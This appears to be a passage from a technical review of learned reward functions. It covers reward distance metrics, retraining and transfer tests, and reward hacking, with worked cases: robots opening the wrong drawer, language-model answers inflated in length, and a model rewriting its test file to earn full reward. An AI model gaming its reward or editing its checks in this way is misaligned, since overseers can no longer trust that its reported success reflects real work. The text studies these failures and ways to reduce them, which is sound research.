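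These numbers hold only for the original corridor. The red-tile reward has a distance of 0 there, but 1.86 once the tile moves to cell 2. After someone rewires cells 1 to 3, and with π now the policy that walks to the goal, the true and shaped reward tables, which are stored by button press, are 0.72 apart.

The distance limits how much true return an agent can lose. Let R₁ be the true reward, R₂ the learned one, and J₁(π) the expected true return of a policy. If training moves an agent from π₁ to any π₂ that scores at least as well under R₂, then

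J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where U does not depend on the rewards. There is a matching lower bound, so whenever the distance is large, some such change of policy loses a correspondingly large share of the available return. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. However, without a value for U, nobody can convert a distance of 0.09 into a percentage of lost return.

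### EPIC and the choice of test data

An older distance, EPIC, doesn't depend on how the environment works. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove shaping with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. Raising Φ(s) lowers both the reward for leaving s and the average reward for leaving s, and subtracting one from the other cancels the change. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two processed rewards over a chosen set of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 for perfect negative correlation.

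Drawing the states independently means scoring impossible moves, such as a jump from cell 1 to cell 4, which is useful if those moves might become possible later. Gleave and colleagues give an example of two rewards for a small grid. Both have the same best route when every move succeeds, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. On a slippery floor, the best route under one reward stays further from a cliff than the best route under the other.

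*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be meaningless for moves absent from its training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when only a few moves have been sampled.

The EPIC distance also gives an upper bound on the true return lost by using the policy that is best under the learned reward, even in new environments, but the bound is loose. It equals the distance times the size of the true reward times 16K/(1 − γ), where K measures how well the chosen moves cover those the policies make. With uniform coverage of the corridor's five cells and two buttons, K can be as large as 50, so 16K/(1 − γ) can reach 8,000.

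Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. Their distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the return lost by optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates are much rougher in continuous environments. For a simulated arm, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy, which should be 0, and 1.71 between the true reward and its negative, which should be 2. The rewards were still in the expected order, but the estimated distances were unreliable.

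A poor choice of test moves can hide even a severe error. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward of a maze except near one spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was below 0.001 on an expert's moves and 0.017 on random moves, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two, which gets past the maze's wall and then wanders. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.19 for one trained on the true reward.

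### Why these distances need a simulated expert

Nobody can run this comparison on a real human expert, because it requires the true reward. If the expert could write that reward down, there would be little reason to collect demonstrations, and inferring it from the expert's behaviour repeats the original problem. Skalse and Abate note that a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

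Gleave and colleagues suggest two partial substitutes. The first is to fit a proxy reward to a very large set of human data and measure the distance from other rewards to that proxy. A reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the proxy plus the proxy's distance from the true reward. For example, a reward within 0.10 of a proxy that is within 0.05 of the true reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. Using this bound still requires an estimate of how far the proxy is from the true reward.

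The second approach is to train several rewards with different methods or data and trust the largest group that agree. This can expose an unstable method, but methods that share a wrong behavioural model can produce the same wrong reward. For example, three learners that assume the expert is Boltzmann-rational would all underrate the distant prize that the short-sighted expert ignored.

### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

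The retraining test doesn't need a true reward, as long as someone can judge behaviour. The tester freezes the learned reward, uses it to train a new, randomly initialised policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, and judges the result. Adversarial methods produce a policy along with the reward, but that policy's success doesn't necessarily show that the reward is good.

If a policy does well while the reward is being learned, that is weak evidence that the final reward is right, because the policy trained on a long series of rewards, each correcting its latest mistakes. The final reward only has to be right near the behaviour that policy has already reached, but a new policy starts somewhere else. Gleave and colleagues measured the difference in a maze from Fu and colleagues' experiments, where scores closer to 0 are better.

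| Reward | Policy trained alongside | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from comparisons of trajectories | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both AIRL rewards look excellent when judged by the policies trained alongside them, but both fail when used to train a new policy, even in the original maze. Fu and colleagues had found that a state-only reward reliably led new policies through the moved opening, so their success may depend heavily on the details of training.

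McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focused on this gap in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of behaviours, which a program labelled using the true reward, so the study is indirect evidence about demonstrations. They used 2,000 comparisons per reward on the Half-Cheetah robot and varied how long they trained the accompanying policy between rounds of comparisons. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward.

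More practice improved the accompanying policy but made the new policies worse. The comparisons came mostly from good running when there were 8 million practice steps in total, but covered the whole range from bad to good when there were 1 million. McKinney and colleagues suggest that comparisons of mostly good running give the learned reward little information about the clumsy behaviour a new policy starts with. The effect did not appear in a simple 10 × 10 grid.

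A second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the agent should stay in one of them. The policy trained alongside the reward rarely visited the other room, so the data barely constrained the reward there, and a neural network sometimes mistakenly gave that room a high value. Some new policies then earned almost no true return. Averaging five separately trained networks made these errors smaller, and every new policy did at least as well as the one trained alongside its reward. Averaging made almost no difference to the policies trained alongside the rewards, so testing only those would not have shown its benefit.

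### Training the reward for retraining

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, changed what the reward learns from. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Improve the policy slightly on the current reward.
2. Measure the squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's in the recorded states.
3. Work out how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy update, and adjust the reward to reduce that difference.

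The method therefore adjusts the reward to make it better for training the learner, and never directly trains it to score the expert above the learner. Szot and colleagues tested the method on a task where a point moves across a plane to a central goal, using four demonstrations. The table gives the squared distance between the point's final position and the goal.

| Method | Policy trained alongside | New policy, same starts | New policy, new starts |
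|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning, an earlier maximum-entropy method, produced the best original policy in the table, but policies retrained with its reward performed worst. AIRL's reward was high along the four recorded paths and low everywhere else, so a policy starting between the paths received almost no guidance. BC-IRL's reward rose steadily towards the goal from all directions.

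However, AIRL's 0.53 is partly due to limited training. All the new policies trained for 5 million steps. With 15 million, a new policy trained on AIRL's reward got to 0.08, because all four paths end at the goal and it eventually found one of them. A failed retraining test can therefore mean that the reward is wrong, that it is right but hard to learn from, or that the training algorithm failed for some other reason.

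A tester can often tell these apart by also scoring the expert's demonstrations with the learned reward. If the new policy earns less learned reward than the expert, training has not found the best behaviour under that reward, and more practice may help. If the policy earns more than the expert and still behaves badly, the problem is the reward. For example, the corridor robot steps back and forth forever to collect the reward for pressing "right", and more training would only reinforce this behaviour.

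Two studies from 2024 found the same gap with rewards learned from demonstrations. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports that rewards learned by standard methods consistently failed to train optimal new agents, even in the original environment. It attributes this to the shortcut of training the policy only a little in each round. Older methods trained the policy fully in each round, so they were in effect running a retraining test each time. Averaging rewards, occasionally restarting the policy and using a more stable training objective improved the results.

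They also searched for a potential that makes retraining faster. In theory, the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, because the best action then has the highest immediate reward and the agent does not need to plan ahead. In the corridor, this potential gives the shaped table, which fails after the partial rewiring, so a reward that speeds up retraining may not transfer.

In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) gave robot arms a known reward for the task and tried to learn a second reward, for moving at a certain speed, from the demonstrations. The policy trained alongside the learned reward reached that speed. A new policy trained on the finished reward did not, even with the same task and target speed. It still completed the task every time, so checking only task success would have missed the flaw in the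 learned reward.

They addressed this by learning one shared speed reward from many tasks at once. When they learned the reward from only one type of task, new agents reached 82% to 93% of the intended speed on that type and 20% to 50% on others.

### Nine seasons of Arctic shipping

All these experts were simulated or performed toy tasks. *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) applies several tests to real decisions from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers through the Canadian Arctic between 2016 and 2024. It divides the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, and at each decision a ship either stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell. The inputs describe ice and weather, the ship's position relative to its destination, and the ship itself. No ship in the main test set appeared in training.

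The study compared three main types of reward. MCE-IRL, a maximum causal entropy method, learns one weighted sum of the inputs for all ships. The study's basic version of AIRL replaces the sum with a neural network and uses the classifier's raw output as the reward. PEMIRL adds a learned description of each ship's habits. The study also tested the original form of AIRL, whose reward depends only on the state.

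The first test was predicting moves by unfamiliar ships, scored by the average log-probability of the actual move. A score of −1.76 corresponds to a typical probability of 17%, and −1.43 to 24%. The retraining test measured how often a new agent trained on each frozen reward reached its destination within 512 steps.

| Reward | Prediction of moves | Destinations reached by new agent |
|---|---|---|
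| None (random moves) | −1.90 | 8.9% |
| Linear (MCE-IRL) | −1.76 | 17.5% |
| Neural network (basic AIRL) | −1.49 | 59.1% |
| Neural network with ship habits (PEMIRL) | −1.62 | 59.2% |
| State-only reward (original AIRL) | −1.43 | 80.9% |
| GAIL's discriminator | −1.38 | 61.7% |

A third test, which compared whole routes, reversed the ranking. The linear reward produced the most realistic routes, at 0.77 times the true length and with a largest gap of 45.6 km from the real route. Routes from basic AIRL and PEMIRL were 12 to 14 times too long. Small errors in predicting each move can add up until a route wanders endlessly, while a crude reward that gets the general direction right keeps routes in the correct corridor. But in the six examples that Vaidheeswaran and colleagues show, none of the linear reward's routes ends at the destination.

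The linear reward was also the one that led new agents to loiter. The share of voyages that reached their destination rose to 38.5% during training and then fell to 17.5%, as agents learned that they got more reward by staying in high-reward waters than by arriving. A tester who stopped at the peak would have missed the decline.

One possible cause is a constant reward for every step at sea. The nine inputs that describe the ship do not change during a voyage, so in a linear reward they add the same amount to each step. If voyages differ in length, a positive amount rewards delay, like the extra 1 per press in the corridor. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues argue that the amount cancels out and cannot affect the route, but this is true only if every voyage lasts equally long. Removing the inputs also lowered their linear model's prediction score from −1.76 to −1.90, which suggests that the inputs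 do matter.

The policy trained alongside a reward was again a poor guide to the reward's quality, this time understating it. PEMIRL's own policy reached only 4.2% of destinations, while new agents trained on its reward reached 59.2%. GAIL's discriminator also trained new agents fairly well, probably because training on messy human data stops far short of the perfect imitation that would make the discriminator's output the same everywhere.

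The state-only reward's 80.9% is the best retraining result in the study, but it measures only whether agents arrived. Agents trained on the basic AIRL and PEMIRL rewards took less direct routes than the real ships. No captain judged any of the routes, and there is no true reward to compare them with. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues call this test "reward transfer", but it is a retraining test on new voyages, because the map and the rules of movement stayed the same.

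### Changing the environment

A true transfer test changes something between learning the reward and training the new policy. The change should keep the expert's goal the same but make the old behaviour fail, as moving the wall in the maze does. The test can also use new starting points, new targets, or a different body, as with the damaged ant.

The result is hard to interpret without three controls. The first is a policy trained on the true reward in the new environment, which shows how well any reward could do there. The second is the old policy, carried over unchanged, which shows what copying achieves. The third is a policy retrained on the learned reward in the original environment, which shows whether the reward worked before the change. State-only AIRL, for example, scored −22.7 after the wall moved, but that isn't evidence of a problem with transfer itself, because its reward had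 already failed with the wall in its original place.

Changing the environment by increasing amounts shows where a reward stops working. Szot and colleagues learned rewards for a robot arm from 100 demonstrations with targets inside a 20 cm cube, then tested the rewards in larger cubes. At 40 cm, new policies succeeded 100% of the time with BC-IRL's reward and 94% with AIRL's. At 55 cm, about 21 times the original volume, the success rates were 76% and 34%. AIRL's old policy succeeded 38% of the time in this largest cube, so training a new policy there on AIRL's reward was no better than reusing the old one.

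The size of a change to the environment matters less than whether it makes the rewards still under consideration lead to different behavior. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent that optimizes this reward will choose the user's favorite outcome in any environment where A is available, however different the environment looks. If A is blocked, the agent will head for C, the user's least favorite. Similarly, doubling the length of the corridor would not help us learn whether the reward depends on the red tile, as long as the tile stays at the goal.

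With a real expert, someone has to decide what counts as good behaviour in the changed environment. The expert can give new demonstrations there or judge the new policy's attempts. The expert's goals may also change with the environment. For example, a captain may accept a longer route when the ice is thicker. In that case, the tester should add ice thickness to the reward's inputs before concluding that the learned reward is wrong.

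### An order for the tests

Running the cheap tests first saves money only if each can rule out something before the next one starts. A sensible order is:

1. Run the separation test with hard negatives, to rule out rewards that prefer the wrong recordings.
2. If the true reward is known, measure the distance to it, using both the original environment and the planned changes. A quick EPIC estimate took Gleave and colleagues 17 seconds on a simple task. A large STARC distance, measured accurately, rules out a reward for general use in that environment, although its best policy may still be fine.
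3. Retrain in the original environment, several times and for longer than seems necessary. This rules out rewards that worked only for the policy trained alongside them. It can also expose loitering.
4. Retrain in changed environments, starting with a change that the remaining candidate rewards would handle differently. This is the most expensive step, because each environment needs its own training runs and controls. It rules out rewards that depend on a coincidence in the original setting.

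The early tests are for rejecting rewards, and using them to choose the best one is risky. In the Arctic study, the original PEMIRL software produced the reward model with the best prediction score, −1.29. New agents trained on that reward reached 35% of their destinations on average, with a standard deviation of 24 points across three runs, and in one run they did about as well as agents moving at random.

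## Optimising the reward and catching exploitation

More training on a frozen reward can make behaviour worse, because agents get better at finding behaviour that earns more reward than it should. This happened with the loitering ships in the Arctic study.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this problem a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the learned one. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

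J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ raises the learned return but lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair of policies, raising the learned return within the set can never lower the true return.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A reward that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot makes a definite choice about every room. This is because the owner loses no more when the robot skips the kitchen than when it skips a rewarded room.

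That safety no longer holds once the robot can act at random. If it cleans only the attic, on a random 90% of days, it earns 0.9 a day on average under both rewards. If it cleans only the kitchen, every day, it earns 1 a day under the owner's reward and 0 under the incomplete one, so the two policies rank in opposite order under the two rewards.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is short if the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two policies. Suppose the pair is unhackable and neither reward gives every policy the same return. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both, and tossing a coin between these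 two can give any return in between. Suppose also that a third policy does as well as a coin with a 60% chance of the best policy under the true reward, but only as well as a 40% coin under the learned reward. A 50% coin is worse than this policy under the true reward and better under the learned one, so the pair is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. Each policy must therefore match the same coin under both rewards, which means the rewards rank all policies identically.

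The result still holds when we consider only policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic. It doesn't hold for finite sets of policies, where unhackable rewards with different rankings always exist.

The rewards that fit an entropy-regularised expert pass this demanding test in the original environment, because they all rank policies identically there. But a reward fitted to a limited number of recordings won't match any of them exactly, and even one that did could fail the test if the environment changed. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable.

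This is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition counts a misranking of any size, even 0.001. It also counts excellent policies that score badly under the learned reward, which training is unlikely to find anyway. For example, it hardly matters that a dishwashing robot's reward ignores the value of solving climate change, because the robot won't learn to do that. Hackability means only that exploitation is possible. How likely it is depends on the starting policy and on how strongly training optimises the learned reward.

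*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition: reward hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than a chosen base policy. This matches what most people worry about, but it doesn't count a policy that improves overall while making a new kind of mistake. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the stricter definition but applies it to only two policies. It proves that a repaired reward is unhackable relative to a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. This result covers the final policy if training reaches the optimum, but not the policies in between.

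### How optimisation magnifies a small error

Training usually includes a KL penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, often the policy that training started from. As in the derivation of RARO's update, the best policy is then

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β),

where x is a whole answer or trajectory. If one behaviour scores Δ higher than another, optimisation multiplies its relative odds by exp(Δ/β).

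Suppose the reference policy does something bad 1% of the time, and the learned reward mistakenly scores it 2 points above everything else. With β = 0.5, its odds grow by a factor of e⁴ ≈ 54.6, and its new probability is

0.01 × 54.6 / (0.01 × 54.6 + 0.99) ≈ 0.36.

| β | Probability of the bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 97% |

This error would barely affect the result of a separation test. If 1% of the negatives show the bad behaviour and the reward ranks everything else correctly, the AUC is 0.99. Choosing the best of several samples also magnifies the error, though with a known limit. The highest-scoring sample shows the bad behaviour whenever at least one sample does, which happens 15% of the time with 16 samples and 63% of the time with 100.

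### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* measures this kind of magnification in robots that otherwise seem to be learning well. A robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. These labels come from the simulator's record of the drawer positions, which the reward models never receive.

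The experimenters started from a diffusion policy trained only on demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They trained it on a frozen reward for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, repeated this several times for each reward, and tested every resulting policy on the same 512 starting conditions. As a control, they used how far the middle drawer was actually open as the reward. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

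| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The experimenters then ran some of the policies on a real robot without further training, for 120 trials per condition. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer-trained policies in 24.2%, and the control policies in 10.0%. Success rates rose with both rewards, so someone who checked only those rates would have approved the Robometer training.

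Whether this is reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it depends on how much harm opening the wrong drawer does. If it does none, the simulated policy improved. If it does about as much harm as a success does good, the policy got slightly worse.

Robometer had also passed a separation test. On the original policy's attempts, its AUC for successes against failures was a respectable 0.850. But the 424 failures consisted of 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 others, most of which made little progress on anything. The overall AUC is the weighted average of the two kinds:

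(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Robometer was close to guessing on the failures that mattered, and the easy ones hid it.

The learned reward averaged 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, and training made both more common. The formula for the best policy shows that light optimisation makes an outcome more common if its average reward is above the average for everything the policy does, which was 0.32 here. Successes and wrong-drawer failures were both well above that average, so both increased at the expense of the other failures.

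A rough calculation comes surprisingly close to the measured result. The averages imply that the other failures scored about 0.18. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome, then optimising with β = 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The measured figures were 27% and 25%. (The value of β here is only an illustration, since the experiment stopped after a fixed number of rounds.)

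Harder optimisation favours the highest-scoring attempts. Robometer scored 20,992 attempts by a different starting policy and the policies trained from it, and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts had opened the wrong drawer. *CriticHack* also includes a simpler form of training, which leaves the policy unchanged and only chooses among 24 fixed noise inputs to it, so it can concentrate on those that score highest. In one such run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

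The same reasoning gives a check to run before training. It involves labelling some of the initial policy's attempts by outcome, scoring them with the reward, and comparing each harmful outcome's average score with the average for the attempts it could replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any attempt. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy, and the initial policy chose a cube by its position. Wrong stacks there mainly replaced correct ones, so the check compared the average scores of those two outcomes. In one arrangement of the cubes, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, and training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts. In the two arrangements where the check gave no warning, wrong stacks fell from 18% to 0.

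The check was right in all nine of the studies that fine-tuned the whole policy, including seven where the experimenters made the prediction first. It needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run. But someone has to think of the harmful outcome in advance, and the initial policy has to produce it at least occasionally, so the check cannot warn about a trick that the policy discovers later.

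### Longer answers outscore the expert

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* gives a language-model example whose reward is simple enough to read. Its method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and the length. A logistic discriminator takes a weighted sum of these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, and converts it into a probability D that the answer is the expert's. The reward is log D.

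The demonstrations were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own discriminator. The discriminators distinguished these answers from those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, with held-out AUCs of 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. The experimenters then used the reward to pick the best of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B, and a judge compared each pick with another of the 16 chosen at random. Excluding ties, the pick won 54.1% of the time for adults and 62.7% for children. The adult result is compatible with no benefit, since its 95% interval, 48.8% to 59.3%, includes 50%.

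*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* suggests that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to achieve much. Another explanation comes from a control in which GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, with the expert instructions for only one set. The AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.875 when different models wrote the two sets. Much of the original separation therefore probably came from differences between the two models' writing, which don't help in choosing among answers by the same model.

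The experimenters fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the demonstrations, then optimised the reward with a small KL penalty. With the discriminator frozen, the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The held-out AUC fell to 0.076, so the policy's answers outscored the expert's in about 92% of pairs. The judge preferred the policy to the original Qwen model in 79.0% of decided comparisons before this stage and 58.1% after it, so optimising the reward undid most of the gain from fine-tuning.

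The discriminator's weights explain the extra length. Length and its square both had positive weights, so each added word counted for more than the last. A negative weight on the squared term could have made the reward peak near the expert's usual length. For adults, going from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the discriminator's odds of "expert" by more than 10, before counting the products of length with other features.

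The main version of PARED refits the discriminator after each batch of answers, giving half the weight to the original data and half to recent answers and matching demonstrations. Once the policy often produces long answers, length is no longer evidence that an expert wrote an answer. With this refitting, the average answer length ended at 648 tokens, the AUC stayed near 0.54, and the win rate rose to 85.8%.

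The experimenters also tried leaving length out of the features. The table gives win rates against the original Qwen model. Comparisons are fairest within each row, because the seven-feature and eight-feature policies went through separate rounds of judging.

| Features and starting policy | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight features, fine-tuned first | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Eight features, not fine-tuned | 67.0% | 72.1% |
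| Seven features (no length), fine-tuned first | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Seven features (no length), not fine-tuned | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Refitting made a large difference only when the policy had an obvious shortcut and used it. Without length as a shortcut, the frozen reward did about as well as the refitted one.

GPT-5.1 wrote the expert demonstrations and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the results, with no humans involved in either. A third language model supplied the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The judge may favour GPT-5.1's style, so the win rates are weak evidence of what a person would want. The reported intervals also exclude variation between training runs.

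In the best run, the policy's features moved further from the demonstrations during training, with a standard measure of the distance rising from 0.0075 to 0.0236, so the improvement in quality can't simply be closer imitation. PARED's advantage also depended on the model. On Qwen, its reward, which uses what the discriminator learned from the demonstrations, reached 85.8% after fine-tuning, compared with 73.8% for a plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. On a second model, Gemma, PARED reached 61.8% and the plain average reached 75.9%.

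### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

The most common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. This limits the damage predictably, but it also limits the benefit because the penalty applies to both good and bad changes. In *CriticHack*, wrong-drawer failures under Robometer increased with distance from the initial policy at every checkpoint, so gentler training would only have slowed the increase.

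The penalty can also be too weak to matter. PARED used β = 0.01. At that setting, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than another becomes e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times more likely, relative to the other, at the optimum. Training stops long before reaching that optimum, for reasons other than the penalty.

*Right in the Right Way* tests the precaution on a task designed to invite cheating. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle, a blank solution file and a test file. It should fill in the solution and return the test unchanged. But the training reward is computed by running whatever test file the model returns, so the model can earn full reward by rewriting the test. The experimenters fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on demonstrations and then trained it on this reward, with β set to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. The model cheated more than 96% of the time at all three settings.

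*Right in the Right Way* attributes the failure to the penalty being applied token by token. A cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens and patterns of an honest one, so its penalty is small. β may also simply have been too small. Passing the test earns a reward of 1, which at β = 0.01 multiplies the odds of a passing answer by e¹⁰⁰. A much larger β might have prevented the cheating, but the model would probably have learned little. In the same paper's story-writing task, raising β kept stories more human-like but reduced the improvement in quality.

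### Adding a check on the outcome

*Right in the Right Way* multiplies its automatic check by the output D of a discriminator that the program keeps refitting, so the reward is

r = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D.

An answer has to pass the check and also look like the demonstrations. On the puzzle task, this requirement reduced cheating to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly matching the accuracy from training on a test that the model couldn't edit. Cheating appeared around step 30 and then faded, probably because it had become common enough for the discriminator to classify it as the model's output.

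If the program adds the two rewards instead of multiplying them, a cheating answer still earns 1 for passing, even when D is 0. On the puzzles, adding them left the model with an incentive to cheat. On a bug-fixing task, the choice between adding and multiplying made little difference, because close imitation and correctness didn't conflict.

Neither the discriminator nor the check works alone. Training on the discriminator without the check kept cheating low but barely improved accuracy. The same happened in bug fixing, where the model learned from the discriminator to make small edits, as human programmers do, but not correct ones. This matters for inferring intent from demonstrations alone, because how an expert's answer looks is much easier to learn than why it works.

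The combination needs a check, which rules out many of the tasks for which people turn to demonstrations. The demonstrations also need to be mostly honest. In the puzzle task, the model learned not to cheat even though about 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. But an ideal discriminator penalises cheating only when the model cheats more often than the demonstrators. The experimenters also report that they reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

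*CriticHack* tried a similar product, multiplying Robometer's score by that of a small success classifier trained on labelled attempts. Starting from a second initial policy, training on the product raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Training on the classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points, also without increasing those failures, so the general-purpose reward model added no measurable benefit once a reliable check on the outcome existed.

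### Taking the shortcut away

Deleting length from PARED's features is the simplest repair in this section, and one of the most effective. *CriticHack* similarly removes information from the pictures that Robometer scores. After each attempt, the program copies the simulation, puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, and renders the scene again. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward, because the drawer looks untouched. Training on these edited pictures raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true reward. On the real robot, wrong-drawer failures fell from 24.2% of trials with the ordinary Robometer reward to 10.8%.

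A cruder version set the reward to zero whenever another object moved. It failed because it also penalised successful attempts, since a robot that opens the right drawer often nudges the others.

Removing information from a reward's inputs also prevents the reward from using it for good purposes. A reward that cannot measure length can't discourage rambling, and one with no data on the upper drawer's movement can't penalise a robot for opening it after completing the task. Someone also has to know which feature is causing the problem. This is feasible with PARED's short list of features, but a neural network that reads whole answers has no such list to edit. *Right in the Right Way* trained a discriminator on complete stories, but it relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short. Giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone made training steadier,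 but a person still has to judge what the expert cares about when choosing what to summarise.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, leave the reward alone and change how the agent uses it. They assume that a designer picks a reward because it produces good behaviour in the environments the designer has in mind. If w̃ is the reward the designer wrote and w the one they really want, then

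P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(k w·φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average feature total of an agent that optimises w̃ in the training environment, and k measures how competent the designer is. Reversing this with Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible true reward. Rewards that lead to the same training behaviour stay equally plausible, unless the agent had some prior reason to favour one.

In one test, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The robot then encounters a map where 5% of the ground is lava. The reward does not penalise lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through. The alternative robot treats the reward as no evidence about lava, because no training map contained any. It plans for the worst of the plausible rewards and goes around. This also worked when the robot had no "lava" feature and only saw 50 raw sensor readings.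 It worked less well when a classifier first sorted the ground into dirt, grass and target. The behaviour then depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a weighted sum of the readings, so the method had to both find a weighted sum that matched the behaviour and work out how uncertain that sum was.

In the corridor, this method would treat the red-tile reward as compatible with wanting the tile, wanting cell 5, or wanting both. After someone moves the tile to cell 1, each end is worth 0 under one of those rewards, so a cautious planner has no reason to walk to either and should ask the designer what to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the method's most important use to be asking the designer questions, because caution alone makes a robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold, as readily as bad ones.

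The method also fails if the true reward isn't among the candidates, and the tested version considers only weighted sums of features. It adds less than it seems to when the reward was itself learned from demonstrations. One of its two approximations runs the agent on the written reward, treats the resulting behaviour as expert demonstrations, and applies maximum-entropy IRL. Someone who already has real demonstrations can skip the first two steps and keep every reward that fits the demonstrations, as Zhou and Li do. The method then adds only the advice to plan cautiously wherever those rewards disagree.

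### A training aid or a statement of intent?

A reward that works only while a program keeps refitting it looks more like a training aid than a description of what the expert wanted. PARED's best run supports this view, because its final discriminator hardly distinguishes the policy from the expert and its weights depend partly on the latest policy's errors. It still retains more of what it originally learned than a GAIL discriminator would, since half of the weight in refitting stays on the original data. The discriminator in *Right in the Right Way* also changes with the policy.

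The complaint is weaker against the seven-feature reward, which stayed frozen through 1,250 training steps and produced a policy about as good as the one trained with refitting. Someone could write down its weights, argue about them and reuse them. But it has withstood only one kind of optimiser for a limited time, and a stronger one might find a way to inflate the helpfulness score.

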